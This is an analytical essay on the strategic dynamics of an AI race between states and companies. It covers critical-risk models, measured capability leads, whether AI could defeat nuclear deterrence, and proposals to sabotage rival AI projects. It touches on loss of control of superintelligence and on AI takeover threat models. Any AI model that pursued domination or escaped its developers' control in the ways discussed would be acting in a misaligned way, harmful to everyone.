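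Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 24, so restraint can be stable if c is more than 24. But once the rival has accelerated, the country incurs c either way and gains 24 by accelerating too, so c cancels out, as Tan found. Abraham and colleagues do not combine the two cases, but doing so gives a critical risk of 1 − 24/c, which is 0.6 if c is 60 and 0.8 if c is 120. The RAND and Tan models therefore give the same result when the rival is certain to accelerate, but only the RAND model also covers a rival who might hold back.

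Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that nobody reaches AGI and both countries collect the returns from ordinary AI. Suppose each country promises to keep to the baseline unless the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. This threat can keep both at the baseline if AGI is unlikely in any one round and ordinary AI earns more when both keep to the baseline than when both accelerate. The threat weakens as AGI seems nearer, because there is less future income to lose. It also works only if each country can tell that the other has accelerated.

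The RAND model assumes that both governments see the same risks and the same prize. A government that thinks c is small will accelerate even if its rival thinks c is enormous, and a rival that knows this has reason to accelerate as well. The model also leaves out the possibility that coming second pays better, because the follower can copy the leader's work. (Philip Root's sabotage game for RAND also starts from a prisoner's dilemma.)

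In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises held by advocates of an American race to superintelligence, that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these premises make racing dangerous for the state that races. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack the project before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers' survival if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own government.

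If these dangers are serious, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (The printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Schelling's formula gives a critical risk of 8/9 for these payoffs, so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could survive even if inspection were far from perfect.

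However, those payoffs are illustrative, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite decision. In this example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than human extinction. Developing the system carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 percent for waiting, so the United States goes ahead.

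The critical risk in this example is 0.1, against 0.89 in the trust dilemma. It is low partly because the United States sees losing the race as almost as bad as everybody dying. The example also includes only one danger of racing, loss of control, and leaves out war and domestic tyranny. An American government that took those dangers seriously, or thought it could tolerate a Chinese lead, would have a higher critical risk and could accept more doubt about China's intentions.

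*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar situation for companies. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will give up first.

### Safer hands

Tan's cancellation also requires the two states' systems to be equally dangerous. A developer that believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe has a further reason to go first. In the winner-takes-all case, leading is better than following by

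π(self)V − I + D[π(self) − π(rival)]

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a developer puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, the premium is 20 when D is 200. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would rather deploy first even if the prize were worthless. When D is 1,000 the premium is 100, so the people most worried about a disaster may be the most eager to get ahead of a careless rival. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this reasoning, since each has argued that his own company or country should lead because others would do it worse. Such arguments also suit people who want to run a leading AI company, so they are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

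This developer's critical risk, worked out in the same way, is 0.3 when D is 200 and 0.7 when D is 1,000. A larger disaster therefore still deters more, but however large D becomes, the critical risk never rises above [1 − π(self)]/[1 − π(rival)], which is 0.8 here. A developer that sees itself as the safer one will therefore deploy if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival otherwise would, even if the disaster would end humanity. Both developers may reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one.

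The premium can become a penalty if going first means testing less. Suppose a developer could deploy now with a 0.6 chance of safety, and is certain that its rival will otherwise deploy in a few months with a 0.7 chance. Going first is better by 30 when D is 200, but worse by 50 when D is 1,000, in which case the developer should let the rival win. The disaster term does not cancel here, even though the rival is sure to deploy, because the two deployments have different chances of disaster.

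*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety level, builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The variable e, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

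If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where μ is how much skill counts, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 0.5. With five teams it rises to 0.8. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. When skill counts for more, cutting corners brings less advantage, so teams do less of it.

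Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams at full enmity each know their own skill, or if everyone's skill is public, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. When skill is public, a leader with a large margin can be careful, but one who sees a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. Tan expects information to create a similar danger near the end of the race. Inspections that show both sides to be far from AGI would calm them, but a state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out its own unsafe system.

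If the cost of deployment is ignored, Tan's payoffs correspond in this model to an enmity of V/(V + D), which is one third when D is 200 and about 0.09 when D is 1,000. With two teams that do not know their skill and μ at 0.5, raising D from 200 to 1,000 reduces the chance of disaster from 0.25 to zero. Although somebody is certain to build the AI in this model, a larger disaster still makes the teams more careful, because a team that cuts safety makes its own victory more dangerous. Tan's conclusion therefore fits a developer whose only remaining choice is whether to deploy a finished system, but it fits less well while developers can still decide how much testing to do.

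### Slowing down while ahead

Developers also choose their pace over months or years, and they can change it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to a top speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

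The outcome depends on the rate at which racing would bring disaster. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that have drawn level cannot keep to a safe pace permanently, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, safe pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both is not, because at least one firm would gain by departing from it. Between these limits, safe pacing and permanent racing are both equilibria. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles the RAND coordination game, since both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone.

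Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The risk depends on the most advanced system, which is the leader's, so the leader can reduce the risk by itself until the rival catches up. Tan's developer cannot do this, because its rival is ready to deploy at the same moment. In one example in the middle range, where the disaster rate is 0.9, the leader races because racing on against a rival that never slows is worth 0.345 to it, slightly more than the 0.340 from slowing temporarily.

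These results give some support to the view that a large enough danger restrains competitors, but restraint may come too late. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause means a long wait in which the danger continues and growth stops. Firms may then prefer to race, even if they would have paced from a safer starting point. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can build a lead with internal models before its rival notices.

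### Liability, shared prizes and common rules

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys, so it does not cancel out. A planner who counted both states' losses would require a prize of at least [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, or 283 in the example with D at 200. Tan sets the penalty at 2D because that raises the preemption threshold to the same level when the follower gets nothing. The developer would hand over the money before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate.

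The equation does not quite match this arrangement. In the equation, a developer pays the penalty only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, whereas in the text it loses the money for any uncertified deployment. If the loss were certain, a smaller penalty of 2(1 − π)D would be enough to deter the developer, which is 160 in the example instead of 400. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for the ruin of the world, and suggests using the rule for disasters that people would survive. A national regulator could impose the rule on companies, but the players in the model are states, and no authority could take a sovereign state's deposit.

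The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower's share is large enough, the preemption threshold rises to the planner's level. The required share is

S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example this share is 0.47, and it rises to 0.49 when D is 1,000, so the winner would have to give up nearly half the prize. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to distribute the profits of AGI. But Tan's race is dangerous because the winner would dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. The clause is more credible between companies under one legal system, or if the lead turns out to be modest. Smaller shares also help if the rival is not certain to deploy. When D is 200, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the critical risk from 0.375 to 0.69.

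Tan expects "warning shots", accidents that stop short of catastrophe, to have little effect because they change estimates of D but not the prize. This prediction depends on the same certainty about the rival. If q is below 1, a government that raises its estimate of D after an accident also has a higher critical risk. If both governments see the accident, each could also lower its estimate of q, because it would know that the other had seen it.

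Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares unilateral restraint with a rule that binds everyone. The paper models three companies that divide their compute among customers, safety and research on more capable models, as AI moves from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute used for capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

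Each company in Gan's model has two reasons to go too fast. It competes for a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan estimates that competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose the assumed speed.

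In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, committed to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop new models. Gan expects that audits could reduce the danger at a given speed of development, but that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster.

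## How large and how lasting the advantage of being first is

In Ellsberg's formula, a first strike tempts a government only if it leaves the government much better off than being struck would. In Tan's race the winner gets everything, so the gap between winning and losing is as wide as possible. Among today's AI companies the gap is much narrower, and a lead usually lasts weeks or months.

### Leads among the top developers

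The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

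These figures count individual models, and a developer sometimes displaces its own, so a company's lead can last longer than seven weeks. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI led for about six and a half months, from September 2024, when it introduced the first "reasoning" models, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them at the end of March 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The lead was this short even though the new method was a breakthrough. Epoch found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use the method.

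By mid-2026 the top developers were too close to rank. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0. That 0.3-point difference equals about eight days of progress at 14 points a year, and each score has a margin of error of several points. Stanford HAI (2026), in its annual index of AI progress, reported a similarly small gap on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the votes.

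Public scores leave out models that developers haven't released. Two mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how those models compare. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that on 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted a refutation too, and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

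Two companies whose models solve the same famous problems at nearly the same time are probably not far apart in capability. The publication dates are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that hears of a rival's result may rush to publish its own. Anthropic's date of 16 October is more useful, since its model could not have copied a proof that OpenAI had not yet published. Even so, the results show only that both companies' models were good enough to solve these problems, and one could still be much stronger than the other.

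### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a developer that falls behind can always start from the best of these. Many of the strongest are Chinese. To express the gap in months, testers usually look for the date when the leading closed models first reached the same score. Epoch does this with its general index and, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, with a separate index of cyber skills. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) use their own sets of tests. The British results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

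| Models | Tester and method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, against American ones | Epoch AI, general index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, suite of benchmarks | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, suite of benchmarks | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
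| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the method. In Epoch's comparison, open-weight models were four months behind on average, but they were also 8 points behind, which is about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to them, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

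Opinion about America's lead swung sharply in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. A week later, government testers found it well behind in another skill. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that, in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap between Chinese and American models could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the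 outputs of a stronger one.

### What an early start was worth

Being first has not kept OpenAI ahead in revenue. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 later spent a year as the top model. But in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue had been $1.4 billion and OpenAI's more than twice that.

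The comparison favors Anthropic, which counts sales through partners in full. Another Axios report, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), explained that this method had raised an estimate of OpenAI's annual revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter figure by the same proportion gives $14 billion, which is still less than Anthropic's. OpenAI's early start helped it build a very large business but did not stop a later company from overtaking it.

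Being behind still costs money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, a far wider gap than a few months' difference in capability would suggest. Low prices and free downloads probably explain part of the gap, but some customers will also pay much more for the best model. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic earns about $9 billion in seven weeks, the median stay at the top. It would earn most of that whoever was ahead, but even a tenth of it, about $900 million, is a strong reason to launch a few weeks sooner.

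Revenue also pays for compute, so a short lead could grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. So far, however, a company that comes second loses sales that it can win back with its next model. It has a reason to hurry, but a much weaker one than a government that expects to lose its means of retaliation.

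### How a short lead might become decisive

All these measurements come from a period when several companies improved at similar speeds. The argument that one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, depends on AI systems taking over most AI research and each generation quickly building a better one. Nobody has yet observed this change, which would speed up progress in what some writers call an intelligence explosion.

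A lead that stays the same length in months would then grow in capability. At 14 index points a year, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. Suppose the first state to automate its research then progressed ten times faster, while its rival continued at the old speed and took another seven months to automate. The leader would by then be about 82 points ahead, more than twice the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The index may mean little at such scores, but the example shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about leads that look trivial now.

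*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes what the leader might do with this advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that advanced AI will amount to a "country of geniuses" in every data centre. The only government with such AI could set it to work on missiles, cyberattacks and millions of self-piloting drones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential forecast of the AI race, expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. The winner could then demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

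There is some evidence about the first step. Epoch estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling roughly every month. This shows that a leading company is handing more of its research work to AI, but spending on agents doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Epoch's general index rose in a straight line after September 2024, with no sign of an explosion. That doesn't rule out a later one, and no current evidence shows whether a much better model would give a state usable weapons before its rivals caught up.

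### Theft, copying and the size of lead required

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept for the sake of argument that an intelligence explosion may be likely, but doubt that it would make one state dominant. Their first objection is that there may be no single level of AI that lets its owner defeat everyone below it. If capability is measured in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first to AGI would then matter less than being far ahead, and states that fall behind have several ways to catch up.

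Espionage can shrink the leader's advantage. A widely used scale grades the security of AI developers from 1 to 5, and only a developer at level 5 can withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level 2 or 3 and expect that reaching 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A state that steals a model's weights catches up at once if it has the skill to run and improve the model and enough compute to run it on a similar scale. In the example of tenfold progress, a rival that stole the newest model every month would never be more than about 12 points behind, compared with 82 without theft, but it would fall behind quickly if the leader improved its security. The threat of theft can also push the owner to use its model early.

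Distillation is slower but doesn't require a break-in, since the follower only needs to use the leader's model as a customer. It works less well if the leader keeps its best model for internal use, as a state seeking military dominance probably would. A follower could also sabotage the leading project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that domination requires somebody to stay in control of the AI. Very fast progress leaves less time to check each generation before it builds the next, so an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that the leader loses control and nobody dominates. This is a sound reason to value being first less, but it should give the rival little comfort, because the rival would suffer from the loss of control too.

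They summarise their case with payoffs for two states. A state gets 3 if neither races, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. The view they oppose gives a state that races alone 4, but they reduce this to 3 because domination is less likely than enthusiasts think, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state with these payoffs loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains 1 if its rival races. The critical risk in the four-outcome version of Ellsberg's formula is therefore zero, and any doubt about whether the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. If racing alone were worth 2, the critical risk would be 0.5. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and their case for restraint also relies on the claim that a state can influence whether its rival races.

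### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A state could have a huge and lasting lead in AI and still be unable to dominate a nuclear power. Fearon argues this from the history of nuclear weapons in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous wealth from AGI would not let a country conquer or coerce a nuclear state.

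He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids how much risk it will run. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. The leader in AI could escape the auction only with a strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

Fearon doubts a disarming strike partly because of how the defender could respond. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to deep lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. A cyberattack on command networks would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices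 into the enemy's country or send them into its ports by underwater drone. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous, and all of them take time. The leader needs time too. An AI might design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, settle budget disputes and train an army to use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a related argument by its researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho, that predictions about AI-made technology often consider how capable the models will become but not how hard the technology is to build.

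In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, said the matter depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, one side is vulnerable for a time. Covering the seabed with sensors would be visible and give the other side time to respond. A sudden improvement in analysing data that a government already collects is more worrying because it might not be visible at all.

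Even then the attacker would need near-perfect results, because a single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Winter-Levy also pointed out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

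Goldstein and Salib are less certain than Fearon that deterrence will survive, but they agree that whether it does matters more than who reaches AGI first. They note that nuclear weapons, an old technology, are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. If deterrence holds, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world, but it may still win many smaller wars. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because no one believed that the United States would risk its own destruction to prevent it. Similarly, a United States that lost the race could probably protect its own territory but might have to let China expand in the South China Sea.

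On this account, the follower loses a great deal but keeps its sovereignty. This changes Tan's model in an important way, because in that model a larger share for the follower raises the critical risk. But Fearon's argument applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear forces. A country with neither such forces nor an ally that has them would have much more to fear from a rival's lead.

### Why a false belief can be dangerous

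The values in Ellsberg's formula are a leader's own estimates, so an imaginary advantage can affect the decision as much as a real one. In the earlier example, a leader who valued peace at 100 had a critical risk of 0.6. Suppose this leader comes to believe that a rival's AI will soon be able to disable the country's nuclear forces. Peace is then worth less to the leader because it could lead to submission. If its value drops to 50, the critical risk falls to 0.2, whether or not the belief is true.

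Such a belief is hard to correct. Fearon expects an attacker to be discouraged because it cannot test a disarming strike, but without a test the defender also cannot prove that the strike would fail. A leader who has been told that the submarines may be visible cannot wait for an experiment to settle the question. Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state in this position might feel an "imperative to strike first".

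The precautions could be dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened government might give more officers the authority to launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless somebody regularly tells it not to. In Schelling's terms, both measures reduce what an enemy gains from a disarming strike, but they also increase the chance of a launch by accident or without good reason.

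Belief in a decisive advantage can also start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. They feared that if the American government became convinced that China was racing, it would accelerate and so persuade China to do the same. Companies have spent so much since then that their assessment looks dated, although commercial investment does not prove that either government is pursuing domination.

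Fearon proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which works whether a leader's beliefs about a rival's AI are true or false. A leader who is confident that enough submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack has less need to know how good the rival's AI is.

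## Sabotage and preventive attack on a rival's AI project

A government that doubts that its nuclear forces could survive a rival's AI might try to stop the AI instead. The attacker here is usually the side that is behind in AI.

### The threat to stop a project

The most widely discussed plan for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival close to superintelligence endangers other states because it may be able to use the system to dominate them, or may lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone, including its makers. A great power would therefore sabotage the project instead of waiting, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to bid for dominance.

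A state could escalate from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally to threats against targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states can already do this to one another, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that governments make the situation safer by discussing which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and by accepting inspections. They also recommend that governments avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

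Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, so a government gains nothing by carrying it out early. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies instead on sabotage, which is deterrence by denial because it makes the feared project fail. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it also gives a government a reason to sabotage a rival that has done nothing forbidden.

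Hendrycks and Khoja call attacks on a rival's AI project preemption, although most would be preventive, and compare them to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas Iran could not, and neither could Iraq when Israel bombed Osirak.

### Where the red line is

A missile launch is unmistakable, so a government that sees one knows what it is responding to. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that AI development has no comparable event. A developer can advance by many small steps, none of which would by itself justify an attack.

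Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at the point where thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help, which MAIM's supporters call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the latest possible point to react. By then the developer may be very close to a decisive weapon, and the recursion may run too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

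Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of such research, would catch ordinary products, because a model that is very good at programming is probably also useful for AI research. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance whether a model had crossed the line.

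Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is long enough for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

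Ambiguity may well make a government cautious, but the comparison with the grid is weak. A state that blacks out a country knows it has done so, whereas a laboratory hands over its research to AI gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the heavy use of coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If so, several companies have begun to cross Hendrycks's line in the course of normal business.

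MAIM also depends on AI progress being neither too fast nor too slow. In a later review of the debate for IAPS, an AI policy institute, Oscar Delaney notes that very fast progress could catch China by surprise, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Sabotage makes most sense at speeds between these, when a rival has both a reason to act and time to do it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that threatens to sabotage any project that crosses a certain line needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed it. The state could threaten ordinary data centres or other assets instead, but governments tend to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on spies at first and add inspections later. However, Jason Ross Arnold argues in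 AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

### Ending a project or only delaying it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware varies in design and belongs to many operators, who can switch off the power if they detect an attack.

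Abecassis also draws on war games in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. In the games he had seen, nothing halted development, even when players used missiles. He admits that this is a small sample. Such results also depend on what a game's designers assume sabotage can do.

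Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a related objection soon after MAIM appeared. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

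These claims are compatible, because interrupting one training project takes far fewer successful attacks than preventing a whole country from ever resuming, and because a blockade lasting months or years is still only a delay. But a delay may be all the attacker needs. If China were seven months behind and set the leading American project back by eight, it would take the lead, provided its own work continued undisturbed. The United States would therefore have an obvious reason to disrupt China's work.

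The threat of sabotage might not stop a determined state from trying to build superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to a successful attack. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, an attempt costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. The state should make the attempt unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of defeating it.

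Abecassis concludes that the deterring state would also have to threaten punishment. If defeat also brought reprisals worth −50, a 60 percent chance of defeat would deter the attempt. But reprisals against targets outside the AI industry make a general war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A state that races anyway must spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and by refusing inspections it reveals its intentions. They also expect the threat to push rivals towards an agreement. This last point seems the better answer to Rehman and colleagues, whose objection assumes that a state gets nothing for giving up. If a joint halt is worth 30 to the state, the chance of defeat needed to deter it drops from 90 to 60 percent, as it did with reprisals, but with less danger of war.

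### What the attacker risks

Sabotage can be deterred if the victim can hit back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to risk American domination than to risk a nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

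Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out an attack, since sabotage disrupts the project regardless. This doesn't address Wildeford and Delaney's question, which is whether fear of the victim's retaliation would deter the saboteur. The power grid example supports their doubts, because an American threat that deters rivals from attacking the grid might also deter them from attacking data centres.

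Secrecy lowers the danger of retaliation but creates other problems. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but a rival that blames a software fault or the wrong country will not learn this. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could also lead to war, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, and both sides might then expect to win.

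Ellsberg's method can show how these risks affect the decision. Let q be the probability that a rival's project, if left alone, will lead to domination. Suppose a state values continued rough equality at 100, domination at 0 and nuclear war at −100. An attack starts a nuclear war with probability w. If there is no war, the attack ends the threat with probability s, and otherwise the project carries on as before. Attacking is better than waiting if q is greater than

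q* = 2w / (s + w − sw)

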